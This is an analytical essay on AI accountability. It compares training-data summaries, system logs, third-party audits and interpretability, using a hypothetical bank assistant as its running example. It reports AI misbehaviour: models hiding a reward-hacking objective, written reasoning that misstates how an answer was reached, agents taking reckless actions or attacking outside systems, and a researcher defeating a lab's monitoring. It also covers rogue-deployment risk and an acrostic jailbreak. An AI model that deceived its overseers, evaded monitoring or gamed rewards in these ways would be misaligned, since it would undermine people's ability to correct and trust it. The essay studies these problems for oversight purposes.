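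Quality has improved much less. Most large developers' summaries get a C or C+ for transparency and between C and D+ for usefulness. GPT-6 Astra has C+ and D+, and Claude Fable 5.1 has C and D+. The best grades went to smaller organisations such as the French company Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative. These grades involve judgement, since the researchers chose how to weight each check and treated optional fields as compulsory, so a C does not mean that a provider broke the law. A high grade can also reflect having less to disclose. Bria AI trained its image model only on licensed data, and the template calls for relatively little information about such data.

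OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026), which the lab graded C+ and D+, is a typical example. OpenAI reports using more than 10 trillion tokens of text and more than a billion images, the top size bands in the template. It names its web crawler, GPTBot, and says the crawling ran from roughly 2018 to December 2025. It also names Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but not the edition it used. In the part of the template for the most relevant domain names, OpenAI lists categories such as "legal and government resources".

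These omissions would matter if the bank's review team suspected that the base model had learned from the outdated mortgage guide. The team could check whether the archive contained the guide if it knew which edition of Common Crawl was used, although OpenAI might still have filtered the guide out before training. It could also look for the publisher's website in a list of domains. The team can learn from the current summary only that the model was trained on a large part of the web.

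The AI Accountability Lab found the same two omissions across the industry. Most providers name Common Crawl without specifying the edition, and none of the summaries the Lab had found by August listed the websites that the provider crawled. The Lab also criticised phrases such as "may use", which Microsoft used to describe its filtering of illegal content, so a copyright holder cannot tell whether Microsoft filtered the data for a particular model.

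### A snapshot or a running record

The main objection to relying on documents is that an interested party writes them at a single point in time to describe what it intends, whereas a trace accumulates as events occur. For example, the log would contain the waiver that let template 7 skip a suitability test, even if BankGPT's model card stated that every prompt template must pass it.

Some evidence suggests that self-interest shapes model documentation. Puhlfürß and colleagues suspect that developers treat model cards as marketing, and the AI Accountability Lab found marketing claims even in the summaries that the law requires. But the bank writes its own log too, and a manager can enter a false test result there as easily as in a card. The log's advantage is that nobody knows in advance which of its thousands of routine entries will matter, whereas a company knows which sentences in a system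 card journalists will read and can word them carefully.

The complaint about timing is stronger. OpenAI states that its figures for GPT-5.5 also apply to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle", so a reader cannot use the summary to tell one release from the next. A developer can reduce this problem by recording changes to the document. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 has a changelog from 11 June, two days after publication, which lists corrections to errors such as a wrong model name on several charts. Readers can use it to see when Anthropic changed the card, but not when a bank using the model changed its prompt template.

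Documents and logs can both record intentions and events. The test results in a system card report things that happened, and an approval in a log can include the manager's purpose. But someone has to write the purpose down, and this is the best argument for documents. Without it, a team may be unable to tell whether a log entry shows a fault, or which fault it shows. Suppose BankGPT's log shows that it recommended a particular mortgage to a customer. If the bank's documentation limits the assistant to explaining products and estimating what customers can afford, any recommendation was outside its scope, even a good one. If the documentation allows recommendations, the team has to work out whether this one suited the customer.

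Documentation is also useful before anything goes wrong. NTIA's *AI System Documentation* (2024), part of a report by a US government agency, argues that it helps people decide where to deploy a system and makes developers think harder about effects such as discrimination. A log is of little use at that stage because the system has not yet done anything. The agency recommends keeping documentation for as long as a system is in development or use, and for some years afterwards. Commenters on its plans suggested three years or at least seven. Without the old documents, the bank might have to judge last year's conversation against this year's statement of purpose.

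Documents are also fairly cheap to produce. The largest companies can most easily afford detailed training-data summaries, but theirs rank well below those of several small developers, so cost is probably not the main obstacle. Secrecy and legal risk are more likely explanations. In August, the AI Accountability Lab noticed that none of the data sources then at issue in lawsuits over AI training appeared in the summaries.

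### Documents made from logs, and logs nobody can read

A document can be updated as the system it describes changes. For example, a script could read BankGPT's log every night and publish a page with the current model version, prompt template, catalogue date and latest test results. The page would look like a model card, but it would report what the bank was actually running. An AI bill of materials that a training platform generates automatically works in much the same way. Puhlfürß and colleagues want model cards to be structured enough for software to read, which would make such pages easier to produce.

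The page would omit anything missing from the log, such as a setting that an engineer changed by hand. The script could not include the assistant's purpose unless someone had written it down. If the bank overwrote the page each night, a customer who complained in March could not see what it had contained in January. The bank would therefore have to keep every version, and together these would amount to a public extract from the log.

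Suppose the bank keeps a complete, tamper-evident log but shows it to no one outside the bank. The review team can reconstruct the conversation in detail, but the customer gets only a description of the log, written after the event by the bank, which has an interest in the outcome. For the customer, the log then loses most of its advantage over a model card. A public card at least gives the customer a fixed statement to quote to the bank, and a journalist or rival can test some of its claims.

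Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favour non-public disclosure, and argues that this cannot by itself create public trust and accountability. That is right about the public, but a log closed to the public can still make the bank accountable to a regulator with the power to inspect it. Publication alone gives readers no such power, so a copyright holder who finds OpenAI's summary vague can complain but cannot make OpenAI name the websites. The AI Office is in a stronger position. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that it sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August 2026, and Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* adds that the Commission's questions covered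 copyright.

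## Third-party auditing

A regulator with the power to inspect BankGPT's log may lack the time or expertise to read it, and the customer cannot see it. A third-party auditor can examine the log for both of them. *Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) defines auditing as a systematic and independent process of gathering and evaluating evidence about an organisation or system and reporting the result to the people concerned.

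An audit therefore needs criteria, evidence, independence and a reported conclusion. At the bank, one criterion might be that every prompt template must pass a suitability test before release. The evidence would include the log, the templates and the test results. The auditor should have no stake in the bank or its supplier, and should report the conclusion to someone who can act on it. For example, the auditor might report that 3 of 40 templates were released without being tested.

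Several other activities resemble an audit of BankGPT:

| Activity | What it examines | How it differs |
|---|---|---|
| Internal review | Whatever the bank asks its staff to check | The reviewers answer to the bank |
| Capability testing | What a model can do | There may be no requirement to pass or fail |
| Red-teaming | Whether skilled testers can make a system misbehave | It finds failures, often without a standard for how many are too many |
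| ISO/IEC 42001 certification | How an organisation manages its AI | It does not judge the assistant's answers |

People often call all of these audits. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* corrects this impression about METR, a nonprofit that tests the most capable AI models, and explains that METR had not meant to claim that it had audited anything.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems published in 2023, requires an organisation to assign responsibilities, assess the risks of its AI, check its own work and correct what goes wrong. A certification body first reviews the organisation's documents and then visits to see whether staff follow them. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter check each year. This process audits the organisation, but a certified bank could still let template 7 skip its suitability test if the manager followed the bank's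 procedure for waivers.

Mökander and colleagues distinguish compliance audits, which check a system against fixed rules, from risk audits, which are open-ended searches for ways the system could cause harm. They doubt that compliance audits alone are enough for LLMs, because the standards are new and one model has many uses.

### Governance, model and application audits

Mökander and colleagues propose three linked audits. One of these, the governance audit, examines the company that develops the model. The auditor reviews the company's management, maps who is responsible for what and creates an audit trail of the model's development, including its purpose, design choices, training data and tests. To do this, the auditor needs access to documents, premises and staff.

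A model audit examines the model before anyone builds a product on it. Mökander and colleagues suggest testing at least its performance, robustness, information security and truthfulness. The auditor needs the same access to the model as its developer has, but doesn't need access to the rest of the company. One of their example tests, TruthfulQA, has 817 questions in 38 subject areas. They caution that a model can score well on it and still be unreliable in a specialised field, which could include mortgages.

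An application audit examines the finished product. The first part checks that the product's purpose is legal and fits the uses its supplier intended. The second examines how the product affects users before and after release. Mökander and colleagues think an auditor can often do this by using public information and querying the product.

The results of each audit inform the others. For instance, the model audit might reveal that the base model often confuses fixed and variable rates, and the application audit would then check whether the bank had dealt with this. If customers were still getting bad advice, the supplier should be told, and the governance audit would check that the supplier has a way to act on such reports.

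Mökander and colleagues apply governance audits only to the developer, because they think auditing the management of every firm that builds on a model would be impractical. But in the BankGPT case, the waiver for template 7 was a management decision at the bank. An application auditor who could only query the assistant might discover the bad advice without learning of the waiver. The bank therefore needs a governance audit too, at least for uses that can lead to customers losing their homes.

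### What each kind of access lets an auditor conclude

An auditor who can only send questions to BankGPT can still estimate how often it fails. If 1,000 realistic test conversations produce no unsuitable recommendations, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3 per cent (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At 100,000 conversations a year, 300 customers could still receive bad advice. The estimate applies only to the version tested and to conversations like the test ones.

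Access to the model's internals allows stronger tests, although they cannot show who approved a release. The auditor can switch off the safety filters to see what the model would do if they failed, train the model further to bring out hidden abilities, or examine its internal computation for signs that it is deliberately underperforming.

To audit a bank's practices, an auditor needs company records and access to staff. Records can show whether the bank followed its own release procedure or published only its best test results. Interviews can reveal that staff routinely ignore the procedure. The auditor must then establish whether the records are complete and the staff are telling the truth.

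Mökander and colleagues use "white-box access" to mean the fullest access, including to the company's documents and staff, but many technical researchers use it to mean access to the model's weights and internal computation. An auditor could have one kind of access without the other.

An auditor with good access to one system can be right about the part examined and still wrong about the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways this can happen. The system may change later, or its components may be unsafe in combination. The company may also have riskier models that the auditor never saw, or may store its model weights carelessly even though its public product is secure. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to assess the whole company, though they leave out companies that only deploy other people's models. The bank would probably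 fall outside their scheme as well.

### Lessons from audits required by law

Mökander and colleagues cite New York City's Local Law 144 as an example of a legal requirement for AI audits. The city has enforced it since July 2023. An employer that uses certain automated tools to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion must obtain an independent bias audit within the year before using the tool, publish a summary and notify candidates.

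The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and racial or ethnic groups. If it selects 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the impact ratio for women is 30 / 40 = 0.75. The law requires the employer to publish this ratio but sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a low ratio and keep using the tool.

In a 2024 study, Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found only 18 published audit reports and 13 published notices to candidates. They could not tell how many of the other employers had broken the law, because the law covers only tools that largely replace or substantially assist human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether their tools do.

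An auditor's findings are of limited use if nobody checks that the audit took place. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of the city's enforcement. The responsible department had received two complaints in two years. Reviewers made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, and three quarters of them never reached the department. The department's staff had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's team found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

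The EU's Digital Services Act gives auditors much more power. Its audit rules cover online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the Commission named the first 19 in April 2023. Each must pay for an independent audit every year, give the auditor access to relevant data and premises, and answer questions. If the auditor recommends changes, the company has a month to adopt a report on how it will make them or why it will not. It must also publish the audit report, though it can remove confidential information. The first reports appeared in late 2024. A single failed obligation makes the auditor's overall opinion negative. The Commission can fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the Act.

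The Act also limits conflicts of interest. An audit firm cannot have sold related services to the company it audits in the previous 12 months, audit it for more than ten years in a row or accept a fee that depends on the result. Some of the Act's duties are hard to audit. For example, a platform must take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against serious risks, and two competent auditors could easily disagree about whether it has.

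For generative AI, the European model is better because the auditor's access does not depend on the company's goodwill. Neither law deals with frequent updates. A yearly audit suits a hiring tool that rarely changes, but the bank could replace BankGPT's template the day after an audit. Impact ratios are also harder to apply to an assistant that writes free text. An auditor could invent pairs of customers who differ only in sex or ethnicity and compare the mortgages they are offered, but would also have to judge differences in tone, warnings and omitted options. New York's reliance on complaints would work badly for BankGPT, since customers may not know that the advice is unsuitable until an underwriter tells them.

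### Frontier-model audits in 2026

Companies agreed voluntarily to the main audits of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models) in 2026, as no comparable legal regime required them. Brundage and colleagues found that at the end of 2025 most outside evaluators had no more access than an ordinary user, usually under confidential contracts. Some gained much deeper access during 2026.

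For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. Each company gave METR its most capable internal model, including the model's raw written reasoning, and confidential information about how the company used and monitored AI agents. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make it highly robust. This conclusion depended partly on the companies' safeguards, which an evaluator could not have assessed by questioning a public chatbot. METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) says that one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort.

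The companies could not block the report, but they could redact their own information or withdraw without METR disclosing it. Readers therefore cannot know whether a fifth company joined and then withdrew. METR acknowledges that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

Later work varied in depth. In September, METR (2026) tested the capabilities of Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, with ten business days of access through an API, the interface software uses to send questions to a model. METR did not set out to verify compliance with Anthropic's policies, and Anthropic could edit the summary. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it made no redactions.

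In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. The team had six members, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). Anthropic provided equipment and office space and gave up any veto over publication, but it can require the removal of certain kinds of information.

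In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR freely published its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. METR was able to disclose the redactions, but readers still have to trust its judgement because they cannot check the missing evidence.

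There is some reason to trust METR's reviews, since they include conclusions that Anthropic probably did not welcome. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its claim that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

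### Who pays

METR accepts no payment for its assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, although AI companies give it free access to their models. It relies on donations and grants, and in August it reported commitments of about $71 million over the previous six months. IT之家 reports that METR refuses donations from AI companies and their employees.

Accenture, a consulting firm, will also place evaluators inside Anthropic, but under a different arrangement. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic is paying Accenture, but Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) points out that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic also acknowledges that there are still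 no standards for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report.

An evaluator that refuses payment can still depend on the companies it evaluates. METR needs companies to let it back in, and it admits that this affected its spring pilot. It set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its conclusions. Most careful auditors would leave out such claims anyway. Allowing companies to withdraw without disclosure is a more serious concession, because a company can avoid an embarrassing assessment without the public learning that it had begun.

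### Levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell how much an audit has established. Their cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Length and access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; API access and limited internal information | Dangers that standard tests reveal; obvious gaps in documents | Gaps between documents and practice; deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
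| AAL-2, moderate | Months; some model internals, records and interviews | Careless practice; selective reporting of test results | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Years; all models and records, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment; major secret training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
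| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several audit teams and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Completely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They count METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risks among the first AAL-1 audits. In more recent work at Anthropic, METR had some of the access expected at AAL-2, but that level also requires the auditor to rerun a sample of the company's own tests and confirm that the models under audit are the ones in use.

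In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 with enough investment, and AAL-4 by late 2027. AAL-3 requires funding from someone other than the audited company, which would rule out Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture. Brundage leads AVERI, a research institute that promotes this kind of auditing. His *The Launch of AVERI* describes the institute as mainly a think tank, though it plans to pilot some audits itself.

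### A complete log, or access to the model

The upper levels rely on good records. AAL-3 calls for detailed logs with cryptographic proof of their origin, and AAL-4 calls for tamper-evident logs throughout the company's infrastructure. Someone must also read these records, with the power to demand missing entries and report the findings. Two cases at the bank show how far an auditor can get with only part of the evidence.

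If the bank gives an auditor what it says is BankGPT's complete log, the auditor can check the log against the hashes the regulator holds and trace the customer's conversation back to template 7 and its waiver.

The auditor should not rely on a small sample. If 20 of 10,000 configuration changes had no approval, a random sample of 100 would miss all 20 about 82 per cent of the time. A simple program can check every change for a missing approval, which leaves the auditor more time to judge whether the managers' reasons were good.

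The auditor still has to look for missing and false entries by checking the log against the supplier's bills and interviewing engineers without their managers present. In August, METR published an investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that 7 per cent of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed. An auditor who trusted every transcript would have misunderstood parts of the incident.

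Suppose the auditor can query BankGPT and examine the model's internals, but the bank has kept no log. The auditor can estimate how often the assistant now gives unsuitable advice and whether it treats some groups of customers worse. That may be enough to justify withdrawing it. But the auditor cannot establish which version answered the customer months ago, what the catalogue contained that day or who let template 7 through. If the bank has since fixed the template, the auditor may find nothing wrong.

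The auditor may not know whether the bank has provided the same version that customers use. Evaluators often have to rely on the company's statements for this information. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI's own answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that its results were not misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025).

The log is more useful than access to the model for investigating a single past incident, provided that the auditor can check it against outside evidence. But an auditor with access to the model may be quicker to find a fault that is still affecting customers, because unsuitable recommendations look normal in a log until someone recognises them as unsuitable.

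### Whether audits give false assurance

Critics worry that people will treat "audited" as meaning "safe". Financial auditing gives them good reason, since Enron and Wirecard both had auditors before they collapsed. Brundage and colleagues blame such failures partly on audit firms that earn most of their income from a few large clients. They also describe an "expectations gap", in which the public thinks an audit rules out fraud but the auditor has promised much less. Mökander and colleagues warn that without clear institutions, outsiders will struggle to verify claims that a system has passed an audit, and such claims could make harms worse.

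One remedy is for auditors to state exactly what they examined, what they assumed and which changes would invalidate their conclusions. For example, a report on BankGPT could expire when the bank changes the base model or the template. This takes little effort, and METR already does part of it by disclosing important redactions. But the bank may leave out these conditions when it advertises a clean audit.

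Brundage and colleagues also want audit firms to disclose their financial ties, and auditors to wait before moving between audit firms and AI companies. They propose an oversight body that could revoke auditors' accreditation, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies. METR's experience suggests that control over access can put as much pressure on auditors as money can, so a legal right of access like the one in the Digital Services Act would probably make auditors more independent than a ban on fees would. New York's experience suggests that the oversight body would also need enough staff to check auditors' work.

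If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues think the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion. The bank would then gain little by withholding the waiver for template 7, because the auditor would report that the bank could not show the template had been properly approved.

These safeguards make it harder to hide a failure to meet the criteria, but they cannot make up for bad criteria. If the bank's suitability test leaves out customers' debts, every template could pass, an honest auditor could confirm the results, and BankGPT could still recommend mortgages that people cannot afford.

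## Technical interpretability

An auditor can confirm that BankGPT's template passed its tests, and the log can show who approved it, but neither the audit nor the log explains why the model recommended this mortgage to this customer. Researchers in technical interpretability look for the reason in the model's internal computation. Hohensinner and colleagues use "interpretability" to mean how far humans can directly understand a model's internals, and "explainability" to mean processes that produce reasons people can understand. A letter from the bank could count as an explanation in that wider sense, even if nobody at the bank had looked inside the model.

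People who ask why the assistant recommended a mortgage may therefore get very different kinds of answer:

| Kind of answer | Example | What would show that it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A causal account of the internal computation | A pattern of activity that represents "first-time buyer" raised the probability of this mortgage's name | Researchers suppress the pattern and the recommendation stays the same |
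| The model's stated reasoning | "I chose this mortgage because your income is stable" | The model makes the same choice when the customer's income is unstable |
| The institution's reasons | "We offer this mortgage to anyone whose repayments would be under a third of their income" | The bank has no such rule, or did not apply it here |

Any one of these can be true while the others are false. A causal account can also be accurate without justifying the result to the customer.

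### From features to an attribution graph

Percy and d'Avila Garcez think explaining an entire LLM is very difficult, if not impossible, because it has billions of weights. Researchers have had more success explaining single outputs. One of the best-developed methods is the attribution graph, a diagram of the internal steps between a particular prompt and the next token. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic.

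The main obstacle is that a model's neurons, its basic computing units, typically each do several unrelated jobs. Knowing that a neuron is active therefore says little about what the model is computing. Lindsey and colleagues get around this in six steps:

1. They train a second network, called a transcoder, to reproduce the work of the model's neurons using "features". Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to a recognisable concept. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million.
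2. They label a feature by reading the texts that activate it. One that responds to Houston, Austin and the Alamo might get the label "Texas".
3. They run the prompt. The transcoder never matches the model exactly, so they add an error term to fill each gap. They also copy the model's attention patterns, which control how information moves from one token to another, and hold them fixed.
4. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one. With attention fixed, the contributions simply add up, and each is *a × w*, where *a* is how active the earlier feature is and *w* is the strength of its connection to the later one.
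5. They remove the weak connections and group features with similar meanings.
6. They return to the original model, suppress or strengthen a group of features, and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

The last step matters most because the graph describes the substitute network and is only a hypothesis about the real model. Some checks on intermediate features are bound to succeed because of how the researchers carry them out, so Lindsey and colleagues put most weight on changes in what the model writes.

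### Dallas, Texas and Austin

Lindsey and colleagues prompted the model with "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it correctly continued with "Austin". The model could have identified Texas as the state and then retrieved its capital, or it could have memorised a similar sentence. The graph contained both a two-step path, from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and a direct connection from Dallas to Austin.

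They then intervened in the original model:

| Intervention | What the model wrote |
|---|---|
| Suppress the "Dallas" features | Other state capitals |
| Suppress the "say a capital" features | Words that are not capitals |
| Replace the "Texas" features with "California" features | "Sacramento" |

The California features came from a matching prompt about Oakland. The swap is the most convincing of the three results, because a model that had only memorised a sentence about Dallas would be unlikely to name the capital of California.

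*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) discusses an example from the same research that is closer to professional advice. The researchers described to the model a woman 30 weeks pregnant with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache and nausea, and asked which symptom to check for next. The model's suggestion depended on features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. When the researchers suppressed those features, the top suggestion changed to decreased appetite, a sign of the model's alternative diagnosis, a biliary disorder. In principle, the bank's investigators could use the same approach to check whether a mortgage recommendation depended on the customer's income.

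### What the graphs leave out

In practice they would probably fail. Lindsey and colleagues roughly estimate that they got satisfying insight from a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from those successes. The bank, however, has to explain the reply that the customer complained about, even if it is hard to analyse.

Each graph also explains the choice of just one token. An investigator could pick the token that names the mortgage, but the fault might lie in an affordability estimate several sentences earlier. According to Lindsey and colleagues, a trained researcher can usually understand the overall picture within one or two hours, not counting follow-up experiments. At an hour and a half per graph, studying one graph for each of 100,000 conversations a year would take 150,000 hours. The bank could use this kind of analysis for a serious complaint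 but not for routine monitoring.

Two gaps in the method are a particular problem for handling complaints. Because the researchers copy the model's attention patterns, the graph does not explain why the model attended to one part of the prompt rather than another. The graph also includes only active features. In one of Lindsey and colleagues' tests, the prompt hid the word "bomb" in the initials of other words, and the model began to give instructions before it refused. The graphs showed what produced the instructions, but not why the features for refusing harmful requests stayed largely inactive. To find out, the researchers had to look for those features themselves, guess at a cause and test it.

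BankGPT's mistake might well be of this kind. If it recommended an expensive mortgage because it ignored the customer's car loan, the investigators would need to explain why the loan did not affect the recommendation.

For the same reasons, failing to find a fault is weak evidence that there is none. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a model has a hidden fault, and uses a method that would find it a quarter of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the method finds nothing, the chance of a fault falls only to about 16 per cent (0.15 / 0.95). Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and warn against exaggerating how ready their methods are for safety audits.

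### Looking inside before a release

The case for examining a model's internals is much stronger when its answers cannot be trusted. Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit known flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. They penalised it for mentioning those flaws, so its answers did not reveal this objective when it was asked about it.

Lindsey and colleagues found a feature in this model that represented the flaws. It was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, but in only one of 100 when they presented the same text without the chat format. One of the model's habits was to add an unrequested verse about the poem it had just written, because it had learned that reward models supposedly scored such verses highly. Suppressing the related features cut the probability of such a verse from about 48 to 12 per cent, which is good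 evidence that the features affected the model's behaviour. But the researchers already knew about the hidden goal, which made their task far easier than it would be for an auditor who didn't know what to look for.

By 2026, developers were using interpretability evidence in decisions about products. Anthropic's April system card for Claude Mythos Preview has a section on the model's internals, which includes large-scale monitoring of internal activity in transcripts from reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful behaviour). In June, Anthropic again combined interpretability with behavioural tests to assess Mythos 5, which still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals.

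Monitoring on this scale is probably more useful for accountability than a few carefully drawn graphs, because it can direct people to the transcripts they should read. However, the developer is examining its own model, and the results, like the rest of a system card, do not cover what the bank adds later. An outside auditor with access to the model's internals could repeat the analysis.

Discovering what a model represents internally does not guarantee that anyone can correct what it does. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) cites a clinical study by Basu and colleagues that found a gap of 53 percentage points between detecting hazards in a model's internal representations and its output behaviour. A bank's model could similarly contain a clear internal signal that a customer is overstretched and still recommend the loan. The paper also cites benchmark results in which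 prompting and fine-tuning steered models better than methods based on a common type of interpretable feature, so if BankGPT gives bad advice, the bank's engineers should probably start by rewriting the template.

### Can the model explain itself?

Many models write out reasoning steps before they answer, and researchers call this text a chain of thought. Reading it takes far less work than drawing a graph, and the bank can store it with the reply. But this text is also model output and may not describe the computation that produced the answer.

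Lindsey and colleagues compared Claude 3.5 Haiku's written working with a graph of its internal computation. The two matched when the model calculated the square root of 0.64. When asked for the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot calculate directly, the model wrote that it had used a calculator. It had no calculator, and the graph showed no sign of a real calculation.

In a third test, the model had to multiply that cosine by 5, and the user mentioned getting 4 by hand. The model wrote what looked like an ordinary calculation and gave the cosine as 0.8. According to the graph, it had divided the user's answer by 5 to get that value. When the researchers varied the user's suggestion, the model's written working consistently ended at the suggested answer, but on the square root problem it always reached the correct answer in the end.

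The bank could run this last check without access to the model's internals. If a customer writes "I think I can afford £300,000" and the assistant's calculation agrees, the team can change the customer's figure to £400,000 and keep the income and debts the same. If the assistant's estimate rises with the customer's guess, it is not a sound estimate of what the customer can afford.

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used a similar design on a larger scale in 2025. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning in only 25 per cent of cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. An investigator who relied on the written reasoning would therefore usually have missed what changed the answer. However, the test covers only one kind of influence, and a model can leave out the hint and still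 describe other steps accurately.

Written reasoning is still worth keeping. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommend monitoring this reasoning for signs that a model intends to misbehave, though they accept that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed and warn that the opportunity may be fragile. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a report for the UK AI Security Institute, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (December 2026) reported that visible reasoning is becoming a less dependable basis for oversight.

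It makes sense for the bank to treat the assistant's written reasoning as a lead to investigate. If the assistant wrote "the repayments look too high, but the template says to promote this product", the team should examine the template at once. The team would learn very little from a statement such as "this suits the customer's income".

### Does accountability require interpretability?

There is a simple argument that it does:

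1. Accountability requires an explanation.
2. An explanation requires knowledge of the model's internals.
3. So accountability requires interpretability.

The argument works only if "explanation" means the same thing in both premises. The first premise is plausible if the word means the bank's account of its own conduct, which Bovens's definition requires, and the second is plausible if it means a causal account of how the model produced its words. The bank can explain why it released the assistant, what it tested and how its staff used the advice without giving that causal account.

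Supporters of the argument could reply that a bank cannot properly account for its conduct if it doesn't know why its system acted as it did. In *Suspicious Minds*, written after a series of incidents in which AI agents attacked outside computer systems, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) defend the related view that AI undermines accountability when people cannot monitor it. The reply has some force for agents, because a company may need to know whether an agent misread its instructions or was pursuing some other goal before it can say the problem is fixed. Even then, the company needs only enough evidence to choose a remedy, and the agent's actions and further tests may provide it.

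EU law is a good test of the second premise because it gives some people a right to an explanation, and courts have had to decide what that involves. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a woman known as CK a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy in an automated assessment. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitled her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The agency told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally, and argued that trade secrecy protected the rest.

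An Austrian court found this inadequate. When CK tried to enforce the ruling, another court appointed an expert, who thought she should receive the mathematical formula, the value the agency had assigned her for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers so she could check the result. The judges asked the EU's highest court how much of this the law required.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, the EU Court of Justice held that CK had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. It also held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy this right, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. MLex's *Individuals must get understandable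 information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) explains that an authority or court must weigh the competing interests if the credit agency believes the information includes a trade secret.

The judgment counts heavily against the second premise. CK would find a graph of several hundred features even harder to use than a formula. The agency could rerun the assessment with a higher income or a different address to see how changes in her data affect the result, without examining any model's internals.

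The words "actually applied" are the best support for the other side. Suppose a bank let an LLM reject loan applications by itself, with no written criteria. A plausible story would not satisfy the judgment, and the model's own stated reasoning might be just that. The bank could test the model instead. If the model rejected an applicant in 95 of 100 runs, but in only 5 of 100 when the bank raised the income by €200 a month, that would be good evidence that income mattered. But an application written in ordinary language has too many details to vary one by one. If the model was responding to the applicant's spelling, the bank might never think to test it. Examining the model's internals could suggest what to test, though at present it might easily miss the spelling too.

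So interpretability could help the bank explain such a decision, and occasionally it might be the only way to discover the relevant factor. A simpler option is for the bank to set its own criteria and have its staff or an ordinary program apply them, since it would then know the principles it had chosen. A lender that cannot find out by any method why its model rejects people has a good reason not to let the model decide.

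Article 86 of the EU AI Act has even less to do with model internals. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. As quoted in RGPD's *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, the person is entitled to "clear and meaningful explanations" of what part the system played in reaching the decision, and of the decision's main elements. The European Commission's *Article 86* page describes this as a right to explanations from deployers. A bank that rents a model over the internet has no access to the model's weights, so it would be strange to read the article as requiring the bank to explain them.

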